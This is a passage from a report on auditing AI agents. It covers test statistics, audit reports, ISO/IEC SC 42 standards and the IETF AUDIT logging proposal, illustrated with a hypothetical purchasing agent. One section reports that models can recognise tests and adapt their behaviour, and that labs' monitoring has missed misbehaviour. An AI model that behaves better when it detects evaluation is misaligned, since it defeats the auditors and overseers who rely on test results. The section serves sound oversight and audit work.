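If the correlation between runs of the same scenario is 0.5, the 300 runs count as about 55 independent runs, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 1% to 5.3%. If all runs of a scenario end the same way, the 300 runs count as 30 and the bound is 9.5%. The auditor can't estimate the correlation from a test with no failures, because all the results are identical. The auditor should therefore report the number of scenarios as well as the number of runs, and spend a limited budget on new scenarios before repeating old ones.

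More runs can't make up for scenarios that leave out part of the work. If 2% of the manufacturer's invoices are in a foreign currency and the agent always misreads them, a test without such invoices will find no failures. The agent would still make 180 wrong payments a month, twice as many as the 1% bound allows.

### Agents that recognise a test

An agent may also behave better in a test than in real use because it can tell that it is being tested. METR reports that three researchers had AI agents examine 19 tests of alignment, which look for misbehaviour, and 36 tests of capability. Recent models could increasingly tell the two kinds apart, often because the environment looked fake or the task was a honeypot, a planted temptation to misbehave. Souly and colleagues found that models could distinguish tests from real deployment when prompted to do so.

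Neither finding proves that models behave differently when they recognise a test. A model may notice the difference only when someone asks, or notice it and carry on as usual. But Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) describes models that do adapt their behaviour, and the effect on a test result could be large. If r is the share of test runs in which the agent recognises the test and behaves well, and f is its failure rate otherwise, the test will show a failure rate of

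(1 − r) × f.

An agent that fails 4.1% of the time at work, but recognises 80% of its tests and never fails those, would fail only 0.8% of its tests and look as good as the best model in Gray Swan's tests. At the same recognition rate, an agent with zero failures in 300 independent test runs could still have a real failure rate of 5%.

Auditors can look for remarks about being tested in the model's chain of thought, though their absence proves little. They can also run an obviously artificial version of a scenario beside a realistic one and compare the results. For the purchasing agent, the realistic version might use a copy of the real mailbox, with old supplier emails, plausible amounts and the usual spelling mistakes. Souly and colleagues likewise built their tests around software that imitates how a company would deploy a coding agent.

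Apollo Research argues that testers need to look inside the model because tests based only on its answers are becoming less reliable. The argument is plausible, although Apollo Research evaluates models for a living and would benefit from that access. Nobody has a complete solution yet. In *How we measure alignment* (2026), OpenAI combines fixed tests with monitoring during training and use, simulated deployment and adversarial auditing, and acknowledges that each approach falls short.

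### Examining real use and following up anomalies

An agent has fewer clues that it will be audited when it does real work than when it is tested, so its work records are a useful check on the test results. A program can match all nine thousand payments with the bank statement, as described earlier, so the auditor needs a sample only for questions that take judgement, such as whether the agent described a dispute honestly to a supplier. The auditor should choose this sample at random to estimate a failure rate, and add suspicious cases separately. If the agent fails clearly more often in the random sample than in the tests, the test scenarios were too easy or the agent recognised them as tests.

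An anomaly is a result that the auditor can't explain. Suppose the agent pays an unverified account in one of 300 test runs. The auditor should keep the full record of that run, rerun the test with the same invoice perhaps fifty times, and then change one detail at a time. If the failure returns only when the supplier's email calls the payment urgent, the auditor can search the March emails for urgent requests and check how the agent handled them.

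Auditors may be tempted to accept the vendor's first explanation for an anomaly. If their report lists anomalies with causes but no repeat runs, they probably did. For the most serious cases, METR published an outline in July 2026 for investigations after an agent misbehaves. It covers the questions outside investigators should answer, the access they might need and how they should share their findings.

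### METR's proposal for unreleased models

An unreleased model has no customers, so nearly all records of its behaviour belong to its developer. In October 2026, METR published a proposal to better inform the public about the risk that people lose control of advanced AI. Assessors would first survey the misbehaviour the developer has recorded, then check whether that record understates the risk.

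The survey depends on the developer keeping good records and giving the assessor access to them. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published in September 2026, sets out how the company tracks, investigates and discloses misaligned behaviour, and came with six reports on cases from the previous six months. But OpenAI chose which cases to publish, and an assessor would need the full list of incidents and the transcripts behind them.

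An assessor needs to check an AI company's monitoring because the record of incidents leaves out whatever the monitoring missed. In 2026, METR staff found new vulnerabilities in the internal monitoring of both Anthropic and OpenAI. An assessor with access to the monitoring system could add known examples of misbehaviour to the material it reviews and count how many it flags. If it flagged 12 of 20, or 60%, then six recorded incidents would suggest about ten real ones. The true number could be higher, because an agent that hides what it does is harder to catch than a prepared example.

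The assessor also needs access to the model itself, to test for behaviour that hasn't yet come up in use. Developers will sometimes grant this. In an earlier pilot, reported in *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (METR, 2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought. The pilot covered risks from agents that the companies used internally between 16 February and 16 March. METR published the report on 19 May, when its evidence was already two months old.

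### What the report has to state

Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to follow a standard structure that covers its scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. A reader also needs to know what could make the conclusion wrong. For a test of the purchasing agent, the entries might look like this:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Scope | Version 2.3 of the agent with a $10,000 payment limit, tested in 300 runs of 30 scenarios from 3 to 14 August 2026 |
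| Exclusions | Foreign-currency invoices, and the training of the underlying model |
| Access refused | The vendor would not provide the model's chain of thought, and gave trade secrecy as the reason |
| Uncertainty | No wrong payments. The 95% upper bound is 1% if all runs are independent and 9.5% if runs of the same scenario always agree. Neither figure allows for test recognition |
| Expiry | 14 November 2026 |
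| Changes that void the result | A new model version, a new tool, a higher payment limit, or new instructions on approvals |

The report should also name anyone who could change or block it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state that Anthropic could veto their review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and they kept all their conclusions. However, their evidence was limited because they based the review solely on Anthropic's own internal report.

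METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) has nearly the opposite problem. METR had much deeper access, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help rival developers. The contract let METR disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. METR also published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know how much of the reasoning they are taking on trust, even though they can't check it.

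If a company can veto the publication of an audit, no statement inside a report can fix the problem, because nobody sees the reports the company blocks. A developer that commissions five reviews and publishes only the three it likes will give the public a false impression, even if each of the three is honest. Announcing each audit before it starts would at least make a missing report noticeable. Companies still need a chance to correct factual errors and protect real secrets. Brundage and colleagues would let the public version omit sensitive details, while the company's board, its executives and in some cases regulators receive the full text.

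### Retesting after changes

An expiry date alone is not enough, because the vendor might replace the model the day after the audit. Brundage and colleagues propose timing checks by how quickly each thing changes. Auditors would review slow-moving matters such as management and safety culture once or twice a year, examine new releases and serious incidents as they happen, and monitor an agent's settings and behaviour automatically and continuously. AIUC tests quarterly, so unless major changes also trigger a test, a new version could go untested for almost three months.

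Lupo, Vo and Locke (2026), in *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)*, go further and would replace periodic reports with a continuous signal. Their software would turn evidence from many tools into pass or fail results, and combine these into a rating for each claim, system and organisation. They compared thirteen existing frameworks and found that these relied on documents and lacked the automation that agents require. Their own framework reached the top level on this benchmark, which they had designed themselves. Continuous checks work well for settings and payment records, but are less useful for judging a new kind of fraud, because somebody first has to recognise it as fraud.

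Retesting often fails because the company decides that a change is too small to mention. The auditor can detect unreported changes by comparing the live configuration with the hashes recorded in the first test. Deciding which changes matter is harder, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has agreed on a threshold. A contract can avoid the argument by listing the changes that require a retest, as in the example above.

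The retest should include old scenarios, so that the auditor can compare versions, and new ones, in case the vendor has tuned the agent to the old set. A small difference between versions may be due to chance. Suppose the old version failed none of 300 independent runs and the new one failed three of 300. Even if nothing had changed, three failures would all fall in the second batch about one time in eight. The auditor should run more tests before reporting a decline, and the manufacturer can lower the payment limit in the meantime.

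## What ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 gives an auditor

Auditors who write their own claims, tests and retest rules for each client repeat one another's work, and their reports are hard to compare. Shared standards can reduce this duplication. SC 42, the ISO/IEC subcommittee on AI, has published or drafted documents on management, impact assessment, human oversight, testing and logging. The logging standard, ISO/IEC 24970, probably matters most for an audit of the purchasing agent, because much of the evidence comes from logs.

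### From proposal to publication

*Directives, Part 1* (ISO/IEC, 2026) sets the procedure for making these standards. Its latest edition took effect on 5 October 2026. National standards bodies that commit to active work in a committee join as P-members (participating members), and others can join as observers.

| Stage | Who acts | What it takes to move on | Usual time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | P-members vote on whether to start the project | Two-thirds of the votes, plus experts from at least five P-members | 12 weeks |
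| Preparatory | A working group of experts writes the draft | Consensus in the group | No fixed length |
| Committee | National bodies comment on the draft | Consensus among P-members, as judged by the chair | 8 weeks or more per draft |
| Enquiry | All national bodies vote | Two-thirds of P-members' votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against | 12 weeks |
| Approval | All national bodies vote on the final draft | The same majorities as at the enquiry stage | 6 weeks |
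| Publication | ISO and IEC staff correct errors and publish | No further vote | Up to 6 weeks |

The fixed periods add up to 44 weeks, not including the time for drafting and answering comments. A committee can shorten the first vote to eight weeks and skip the committee stage. It can also skip the final vote if the enquiry leads to no technical changes. With all three shortcuts, the fixed periods add up to 26 weeks.

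Abstentions and negative votes without technical reasons don't count in the enquiry and approval votes. If only P-members vote, the limit on negative votes is the harder condition to meet, because it requires three-quarters of the votes to be in favour. Eight votes against out of thirty would stop a draft.

ISO and IEC define consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition from an important interest. Opponents have a right to be heard but no veto. For example, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) record that the subcommittee sent a proposed specification on the reliability of AI systems to a vote over objections from Australia, the UK and the US.

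### The progress of the logging standard

SC 42 registered the logging project on 15 March 2024, according to Genorma's catalogue entry *ISO/IEC AWI 24970*. Working Group 1, which handles foundational standards, took on the project, with Adam Leon Smith of the UK as project editor. The enquiry vote ran from 18 November 2025 to 10 February 2026, according to SIST's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the Slovenian edition of the draft. On 5 June, Smith (2026) reported in *Two standards, one architecture* that the text had just become a final draft.

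The AI system logging standard was still a final draft in late August, and StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, an undated listing, gives the same status. Anyone citing the standard in a contract should check ISO's catalogue first. An auditor can already work from the final draft with little risk, since the rules forbid technical changes at this stage. But national bodies can still reject the whole text, so an audit report should call it a draft until ISO and IEC publish it.

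Until October 2026, a committee chose one of three tracks for each new project, giving it 18, 24 or 36 months to reach publication. The time ran from members' approval of the proposal, according to a planner from ISO. The enquiry draft had to be ready 12 months before the deadline, which left 6, 12 or 24 months to write it. Translation, voting, replies to comments and publication took up the last year. The logging project's dates fit the 36-month track, or the 24-month track with the nine-month extension that the old rules allowed.

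The new edition of the Directives abolished the tracks. In May, ISO (2026) told its committees that every project now has 36 months to reach the approval stage. ISO and IEC automatically cancel projects that miss this limit, and they also cancel those that haven't reached the enquiry stage six months before it. An International Standard can get one extension of up to 12 months. According to 濱岡's (2026) briefing for the Japanese Standards Association, *ISO/IEC Directives Part1 2026年版の改訂ポイント*, the limit also covers work already under way, and projects that already had an extension move to 36 plus 12 months.

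ISO presents the change as stronger discipline, but it also loosens one constraint. The old deadlines ran to publication, while the new one runs only to the start of the approval stage. A project that used its full extension could take 48 months, plus roughly three more for the vote and publication. Committees must still set the shortest target dates they can, but a committee that promises a standard in 18 months and takes 30 no longer faces automatic cancellation.

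The logging standard's scope changed during drafting. The original scope covered common capabilities, requirements and "a supporting information model" for logging events. An information model sets out what each record contains and how records relate, so it could give auditors the same fields to look for in every vendor's log. In October 2024 SC 42 reworded the scope to offer requirements and guidance on such a model. The description of the final draft in DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a German project listing, mentions only capabilities and requirements. The text may still include the model, but an auditor who wants common fields should check that it does before buying a product that "conforms to 24970".

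The scope also concerns events in general, so the auditor still has to specify which ones matter. For the purchasing agent, these might be each payment, its approval and any change to a supplier's account number. The enquiry draft was meant for use with a risk management system, which could help a company choose the events. But a company that overlooked the risk of a changed account number might have no reason to log such a change.

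### What a 42001 certificate proves

ISO/IEC 42001 is SC 42's best-known standard for organisations. It came out in December 2023 and sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to control its use of AI. Organisations of any size that provide or use products with AI can apply it, according to iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *Information technology* (2026). The organisation has to assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, audit itself, have senior managers review the results, and correct what goes wrong. An annex lists 38 controls, and the organisation can leave one out if it justifies the omission in writing.

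Suppose a certifier visits the manufacturer in February and examines how it manages the purchasing agent. The certifier reads the risk assessment, which lists duplicate payments. It then interviews the finance director about approvals, samples records, and sees that staff investigated an earlier mistake. The manufacturer gets its certificate, but in March the agent pays a supplier twice.

The certificate can still be correct. It covers the management system, and a good one may let an error through, provided that somebody notices the error and deals with the cause. A buyer or lender who reads the certificate can draw some conclusions about the agent and not others:

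| Question | What the certificate supports | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Is somebody responsible for the agent? | Yes, if the agent is within the certificate's scope | The manufacturer's list of responsibilities |
| Did the company consider what could go wrong? | It had a working process for doing so | The risk assessment for this agent |
| Does the agent's log include every payment? | The company had decided when to keep logs | A comparison of the log with the bank statement |
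| Did the finance director approve every March payment over $10,000? | Nothing | The bank statement and the approval system's log |
| Would the agent pay a forged invoice? | Nothing | Tests with forged invoices |

ISO/IEC 42001 sets no maximum error rate for agents. The manufacturer chooses its own criteria for acceptable risk, so it could decide in writing to tolerate ninety wrong payments a month. A certifier might still question whether the manufacturer had considered the suppliers affected.

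Scope causes more trouble in practice, because a company can certify one department or product and leave out the rest. The vendor's certificate might cover the team that develops the purchasing agent but not the one that hosts it. The manufacturer's certificate might cover only an older demand-forecasting system. Both companies could truthfully advertise themselves as "ISO 42001 certified", so a buyer should ask for the scope statement and the list of controls the company left out.

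The certificate still has some value despite these limits. Agents change often, and a company that tracks changes, assigns responsibility and reviews incidents is more likely to catch a new fault between audits. An auditor of the agent can also save time by starting from the certifier's findings, but shouldn't accept the certificate as evidence for a claim about the agent's payments.

### Who audits the certifiers

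A certificate's reliability also depends on who issued it. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify organisations against 42001. It adds AI-specific rules to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems. In the terms used earlier, 42001 is a system standard and 42006 is an audit standard.

The competence rules require the certifier to show that its people understand AI systems and their risks as well as management systems. Audit team members can have different skills, and a technical expert can join as long as an auditor directs the work. This partly addresses Brown's complaint that few auditors have both kinds of skill. To examine the manufacturer, a team might combine an experienced auditor of financial controls with an engineer who has built agents. The engineer would judge whether the company's controls suit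 an agent, but the visit still wouldn't be a test of the agent itself.

Most of the impartiality rules come from 17021-1. A certifier can't sell consultancy on management systems, and can't certify a client whose internal audits it carried out in the previous two years. The people who did the audit can't decide whether to grant the certificate. The general standard describes payment by the client as a threat to impartiality but allows it. On Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale, such a certifier would score 2 out of 3 for independence from the auditee's control.

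An accreditation body, such as UKAS in the UK, checks that the certifier follows 17021-1 and 42006 by reviewing its files and watching some of its audits. Accreditation bodies in different countries evaluate one another under international agreements, so that a buyer in Japan can rely on a certificate issued in Britain. A certifier can also sell certificates without accreditation, and a customer may not notice the difference. The buyer should check that the accreditation covers 42001, because a certifier may be accredited only for quality or information-security management.

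The accreditor checks the certifier and the certifier examines the manufacturer, but none of them has to run the purchasing agent. A fault that appears only when the agent reads a certain kind of invoice can therefore go undetected even if all three do their jobs.

SC 42 has started work on schemes for certifying AI systems themselves. In October 2024 it set up a joint group with CASCO, ISO's committee on conformity assessment, to write ISO/IEC 42007. The planned document is high-level guidance for organisations that design certification schemes, so someone would still have to write a scheme for agents, with its own tests and pass marks.

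### Documents for examining the agent

ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, gives guidance on assessing how an AI system affects individuals and society. According to the standards catalogue Genorma, it covers how and when to carry out an assessment, at which stages of a system's life, and how to document it. An auditor could use it to look for gaps in the manufacturer's own assessment. That assessment might cover the company's losses but leave out a small supplier that can't pay its staff because the agent wrongly withheld a payment. Because 42005 is guidance, an auditor who wants to report a violation first has to turn the relevant advice into a requirement, for example in the audit contract.

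ISO/IEC 42105, a separate draft on human oversight, could help an auditor ask whether the finance director has the time, information and authority to reject a payment, which an approval log can't show. Auditors should check the draft's current stage before citing it, and treat it as a source of questions until ISO and IEC publish it.

The testing series, ISO/IEC 42119, is closer to the work of running an agent. SC 42 agreed in October 2024 to combine two existing projects into the series. Part 2, an overview of testing, entered publication in August 2025. According to the iTeh Standards catalogue entry, *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2*, this part describes how established software-testing techniques apply to AI systems and matches them to the stages of a system's life. One established technique is boundary value analysis, which puts test cases on either side of a limit.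 To test the purchasing agent this way, the auditor would send it invoices for $9,999, $10,000 and $10,001 and see which ones it refers to the finance director. The auditor has to supply the invoices and decide how many mistakes to allow.

Part 3 covers verification and validation. In 2024, SC 42 extended that work by nine months, moving the target publication date to 10 July 2026. Singapore has since proposed a Part 8, on benchmarking and red-teaming generative AI. It announced the proposal on 20 April 2026, the first day of an SC 42 meeting it was hosting (Indiplomacy, 2026). Part 8 could be more useful than the overview for testing an agent built on a language model. But if members approve the proposal in late 2026, the new rules would allow it until late 2029 to reach the approval stage.

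SC 42 is also working on common data fields for incident reports (project 25870). ISO's project page shows that a working group has prepared a draft. These fields would let an auditor compare incidents across companies, or check whether a vendor reported the same incident differently to two customers.

None of these documents is specifically about agents. An auditor can apply their general advice to an agent, but has to add the parts that matter most for agents, such as which tools the agent can use, how several agents share work, and whether an approval covers the exact action the agent takes.

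### Reach and legitimacy

These standards have wide international backing. SC 42's parent committee has 47 national bodies and more than 4,500 experts, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1's *JTC 1 Business Plan 2025* (2026). More than 250 experts from over 35 countries attended the Singapore meeting. World Trade Organization rules give International Standards a special status, and countries can adopt these standards as their own. Slovenia, for example, published the European edition of 42001 in May 2026. A manufacturer with suppliers in ten countries would find it much easier to agree with them on an ISO/IEC standard than on a checklist from one audit firm.

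The procedure also gives critics a real chance to influence the text, because committees have to respond to every comment they receive. Attendance is less even than the membership figures suggest. SC 42's October 2024 list of reappointed project editors has 27 entries, with editors from 12 countries, none in Africa or Latin America. A national body from another country can vote on the text, but by then the editors and working group have made most of the choices.

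Companies also have more influence than the voting rules suggest. Only national bodies vote, but experts usually depend on an employer to pay for their time and travel, and a large AI company can spare staff more easily than a small evaluator or a consumer group. The Directives require project leaders to set aside their national position, but the same clause doesn't require them to set aside their employer's interests.

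SC 42 can reasonably argue that it needs people who have built AI systems, since a logging standard written without them might require records that no system can produce. The committee also works with outside organisations, which can comment and in some cases propose projects. These are good reasons to include industry experts, but other interests may still have less weight. A buyer should be most cautious where a requirement lets a company choose its own threshold, as 42001 does with acceptable risk, because companies benefit from that freedom.

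### Pace, price and missing tests

SC 42's own decisions cast doubt on ISO/IEC JTC 1's description of its standards as "timely". At its October 2024 meeting, SC 42 supported nine-month extensions for two projects and moved three others to a 36-month timetable. The UK objected to two of these five changes and Japan to a third. One meeting isn't a fair sample of the whole programme, but the logging standard also took more than two years to reach final draft.

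The committee argues in its defence that national bodies need time to read and translate drafts and to settle disagreements, and that a widely accepted standard can last for years. This is convincing for logging, because an auditor will need the payee, amount and approval of each payment whichever model the vendor uses. It is much less convincing for red-teaming, because attackers can invent a new kind of forged invoice while members are still voting on how to test for the old ones.

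SC 42 has faster options. When a subject is still developing, it can publish a Technical Specification, which skips the enquiry stage and needs two-thirds of P-members' votes in an eight-week ballot. For an urgent market need, a simple majority can start work on a Publicly Available Specification. These routes save voting time, but drafting can still be slow. The planned specification on verification and validation, now Part 3 of the testing series, needed its nine-month extension.

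Price is a smaller problem for auditors than for the public. DIN sells the logging draft from 76.70 euros, according to DIN's *ISO/IEC DIS 24970* (2025). Six documents at that price would cost about 460 euros, which is little compared with the cost of an audit. But a supplier who wants to know what the manufacturer's certificate means would also have to pay, and copyright limits how much of a standard an auditor can reprint in a public report. Sales help fund standards bodies' work, so free access would require other funding. Meanwhile, auditors can help by explaining each requirement in their own words and publishing the evidence they used to judge it.

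The lack of executable tests is a bigger problem for auditors. They can't run the logging standard on the purchasing agent's records, and the testing series doesn't include forged invoices to test the agent with. SC 42 might answer that its standards have to work for hospitals, factories and banks, whose systems don't share one log format or one set of tests. A general text also stays useful when software changes.

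That argument explains why one test can't serve everyone, but SC 42 could still produce tests for particular uses. The Directives pause a project's development time while several laboratories try out a test, so a committee could check that they get the same result without losing any of that time. They also include a procedure for publishing standards as databases, which could suit a collection of test cases. In October 2024 SC 42 approved a formal liaison with MLCommons, a consortium that builds AI benchmarks. The Directives let an organisation with that kind of liaison propose new projects, so MLCommons could propose a test suite for purchasing agents.

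## What the IETF gives an auditor

SC 42's standards mostly concern what one organisation does with its own AI systems, but an agent's work often involves several organisations. If the manufacturer's purchasing agent passes a payment to a payment company's agent, which then instructs a bank, the auditor needs logs from all three organisations that can be matched with one another. The IETF already writes rules for how different companies' computers exchange data, so it is a natural place to agree on a shared log format. Some of its participants proposed one in May 2026, and the work is still at an early stage.

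### How the IETF reaches agreement

Anyone can join the IETF's work by subscribing to a mailing list, and its documents are free to read. Although people take part as individuals, many have employers with an interest in the result. Kasselman and colleagues, who wrote the draft on agent authorisation that Zhao's email example builds on, work for Defakto Security, AWS, Zscaler, Ping Identity, OpenAI and Okta.

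A proposal usually starts as an Internet-Draft, which expires after six months unless its authors update it. If no existing group covers the subject, supporters can ask for a BoF, or "birds of a feather" session. IETF's *Birds of a Feather (BOF)* describes these sessions as initial discussions of a topic. The area directors, who each oversee part of the IETF's work, decide which BoFs take place. For the first meeting of 2026, the IETF gave them three weeks after the proposal deadline to decide.

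After a successful BoF, supporters revise a charter that lists what a new working group will produce, and the area directors ballot on it. In August 2026 they balloted on a charter for a proposed group on how agents discover one another (IETF, 2026). A chartered working group can adopt someone's draft, change it and submit it for approval. Approved documents become RFCs ("Requests for Comments"). Some RFCs are standards, and others only give information or advice.

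A draft's file name shows a buyer how far it has progressed. Names that begin with "draft-ietf-" belong to working groups, while a name such as "draft-kuehlewind-" marks an individual draft, which only its authors support. A vendor that advertises compliance with "an IETF draft" may be following an individual draft.

Working groups decide by rough consensus. The chairs judge whether the group has properly considered every objection, and they can go ahead even if some objectors remain unconvinced. Chairs may ask people to hum or raise their hands, but they don't treat the result as a vote. According to btw.media's *the humming test and the problem of reproducibility*, the IETF's guidance is that a hum should begin a conversation, not end it.

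A BoF on communication between agents in July 2026 showed why a count can mislead. The IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026), a draft that a co-chair compiled with an AI agent, record that 154 people wanted a working group with the proposed charter and 51 did not. But only 38 thought the charter's initial scope was correct, and 124 thought it wasn't. The chairs planned to reopen the scope on the mailing list.

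The IETF also gives weight to running code, meaning working software that follows a draft. If two teams separately build software for the same draft log format and can't read each other's records, the draft needs more work. The IETF held a free hackathon for this kind of trial on 14 and 15 November 2026. A specification can still enter the standards track without running code, and it needs two independent implementations only to reach the highest level.

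The IETF doesn't certify products or check them against its standards, so a vendor's claim to follow one is unverified until somebody tests it. Drafts aren't binding, and every draft carries a warning not to cite it except as work in progress. If the manufacturer still wants its vendor to follow a draft, the contract should name the exact version.

### The AUDIT proposal

The proposal for shared audit records is called AUDIT, short for Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) describes its design. Kühlewind works for the telecoms company Ericsson, and Birkholz for the German research institute Fraunhofer SIT.

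They published a first version in May 2026 with a draft charter. On 20 May, two days before the pair had to decide whether to request a BoF, Birkholz sent the charter to a neighbouring working group (*New draft on AI Agent Auditing and proposed BoF/WG charter*, 2026). The charter proposed an architecture, data models for audit records, extensions to existing protocols, and advice on deployment. It excluded auditing policies and compliance frameworks. An auditor would therefore get a common set of fields but still have to decide which payments to check and what counts as a violation.

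In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kühlewind (2026) requested a session for about 100 people that would lead directly to a working group. Pam Dingle of Microsoft joined as a third proponent. The IETF declined on 6 July and gave no reason in the request's public history.

Kühlewind and Birkholz revised the architecture in September, and AUDIT had its BoF at the IETF meeting in San Francisco in November. The agenda set aside 90 minutes for it. Three speakers were to present uses: one for ordinary users, one for companies setting up cloud services, and one for audits of audio and text. Half an hour of open discussion about the scope and charter would follow, and then the chairs would put questions to the room. Flanagan (2026) wrote in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that the question of how to identify agents recurred throughout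 the whole meeting.

The area directors have to approve a charter before a working group exists, even if the show of hands at a BoF is favourable. Anyone who wants to cite AUDIT in a contract should first check the IETF's public database for an approved charter.

### One request, two agents and a bank

Kühlewind and Birkholz point out that ordinary logs typically record events such as "payment executed" with no clear link to what the user wanted or who approved it. Their architecture would connect four types of record.

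Suppose a clerk at the manufacturer asks the purchasing agent to pay invoice 4471, for $7,600. The agent may read invoices but not pay them, so it asks the finance director for permission. It then hands the job to the payment company's agent, which instructs the bank. With invented details, the records might look like this:

| Event | Type of record | Main contents | Previous record |
|---|---|---|---|
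| R1: the clerk makes the request | Interaction | The clerk's identity and the words "Pay invoice 4471" | None |
| R2: the finance director approves it | Authorisation transition | The purchasing agent, which could only read invoices, may now also make one payment of up to $8,000 | R1 |
| R3: the purchasing agent passes on the job | Delegation | The payment company's agent may make one payment of up to $8,000 within 30 minutes | R2 |
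| R4: the bank pays | Action | $7,600 paid to the supplier on the manufacturer's behalf, under the permission in R3 | R3 |

All four records carry the same trace identifier, a label for the whole job. The purchasing agent sends this label to the payment company with its web request. The label could go in a header or inside the access token, a digital pass that proves what the agent may do. The payment company's agent then sends the label to the bank. Each organisation writes its own records with the same label, so no central computer has to monitor the whole process.

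The auditor collects the records with that label and works backwards from the payment. R4 leads to R3, and the auditor checks that the bank paid no more than the limit and before the permission expired. R3 leads to R2, which shows whether the purchasing agent passed on more authority than it had and whether the director approved the payment beforehand. R2 leads to R1 and the clerk's original request.

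Permissions can change several times during a long job. By replaying the authorisation records in order, the auditor can work out what the agent was allowed to do at 10:02, even if the director withdrew the permission at 10:05.

The links can also show where a job went wrong. Kühlewind and Birkholz give the example of a traveller who asks for a cheap flight and gets a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. The traveller's agent, a booking agency's agent and an airline's agent all handled the request. With linked records, the traveller could find the step where the request changed and know whom to ask for a refund.

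The September text is inconsistent about who writes the action record. One passage assigns it to the agent, and another assigns it to the place where the action takes effect, in this example the bank. An auditor should insist that the bank write the record.

### Transparency logs and remote attestation

After a dispute, the manufacturer could rewrite R2 and claim that the director had approved only $5,000. To prevent this, AUDIT would use a transparency log based on the IETF's SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust) design. A recording service signs R2 and sends it to a log that another organisation runs. The log's operator adds it to a list that can only grow, and returns a receipt that proves its place there. An altered R2 won't match the receipt. The receipt works like the bank's checkpoint for the toy log, but covers a single record. Neither can reveal changes made before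 it was created, so Kühlewind and Birkholz want consequential records registered before they leave the system that produced them, or as soon as the network allows.

AUDIT would use attestation to show which program wrote a record, following another IETF design, RATS (Remote Attestation Procedures). The record can include the attestation evidence or the result of checking it. If no evidence is available, Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest recording that.

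Both protections are optional, so a vendor could follow the AUDIT architecture without either. The architecture also allows each agent's operator to store that agent's records, although Kühlewind and Birkholz point out that this requires more trust in the operator. An auditor would therefore learn little about the quality of the evidence from a vendor's claim to follow the architecture. On Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale, an R2 that only the manufacturer's provider controls scores 1 for evidence independence, while a signed R2 with a receipt from an outside log could score 2.

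The RATS architecture became an RFC in January 2023. The SCITT architecture was still a draft (version 22) when Kühlewind and Birkholz cited it in September 2026. Birkholz is an author of both architectures, and so knows the technology well but also has a stake in its use.

Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their architecture doesn't solve the problem of a service refusing to record what happened, or of all the operators colluding.

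### The draft that a working group has adopted

WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments) is a working group on how programs identify themselves to one another. While AUDIT needed a working group, WIMSE adopted a related draft by Kasselman and colleagues. WIMSE's own version, draft-ietf-wimse-aims, had replaced theirs by 9 September 2026. Kasselman and colleagues described how agents can use existing protocols, without defining new ones. The existing protocols include WIMSE's designs and OAuth, a widely used system for giving programs limited permissions.

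Adoption means the group has agreed to work on the text, not that it agrees with every line. The July version was also meant to become an "Informational" RFC, which would not be a standard even when finished.

Critics have pointed out that the draft requires audit logs to include an agent's action, but not details such as the recipient. A log could therefore meet the rules if it showed that the purchasing agent made a payment but not whom it paid. An auditor couldn't use that log to check whether the agent paid only approved suppliers. Nian and colleagues described this missing-field problem, which signatures and receipts can't fix.

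The sample records in the AUDIT architecture have the same gap. One shows that an agent created a calendar event, but not the date or the guests. Another lets a second agent send email until 10:30 without limiting who may receive it. Kühlewind and Birkholz describe the field names as placeholders, so later versions could easily add the details. One of the building blocks they list, an OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests, already lets a permission specify a payee, an account and an amount. For now, the manufacturer has to require those fields in its contracts.

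### Overlap, haste and rival drafts

Thomas Fossati, an engineer who replied to the first announcement, saw "quite a lot of overlap" with four working groups, and Birkholz passed on his warning. Kühlewind's BoF request listed six groups. If two groups define different fields for the same approval, auditors will have to translate between them.

Kühlewind and Birkholz answer that they reuse the other groups' work and add only the links. This is mostly convincing. OAuth can show what permission the payment company's agent had, and WIMSE can show which program presented it, but neither connects the payment to the clerk's request. Flanagan (2026), in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, also found less direct duplication than one might expect among groups working on AI, but the IETF groups discussed there deal with publishers' preferences and automated visitors to websites, which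 have little to do with audit records.

AUDIT's overlap with the proposed group on agent communication is harder to dismiss. At that group's July session, some participants wanted it to focus on passing context along a chain of agents, which is also how AUDIT would link its records. If both groups go ahead, one should define the shared label and the other reuse it.

Reusing OAuth also has a practical drawback. Sweeney, an engineer who commented on the charter, asked for guidance on chains in which some steps use cookies or API keys (fixed passwords for programs) instead of OAuth. If the bank accepts only an API key, the payment company has no standard way to show it the permission in R3, so the chain breaks just before the payment.

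Stephen Farrell, a participant in the July session, thought it was too early to standardise. Farrell argued that the authorisation information agents would pass around is very complicated, and that nobody has built a proof of concept showing that systems can handle it safely. Farrell suggested waiting for others to produce one and then filling the gaps. There is some reason for caution in the session's figures, since 137 people were willing to write or review drafts but only 42 were willing to implement the protocols. AUDIT's request in May named no definite implementation, though it mentioned the logging framework OpenTelemetry as a possibility.

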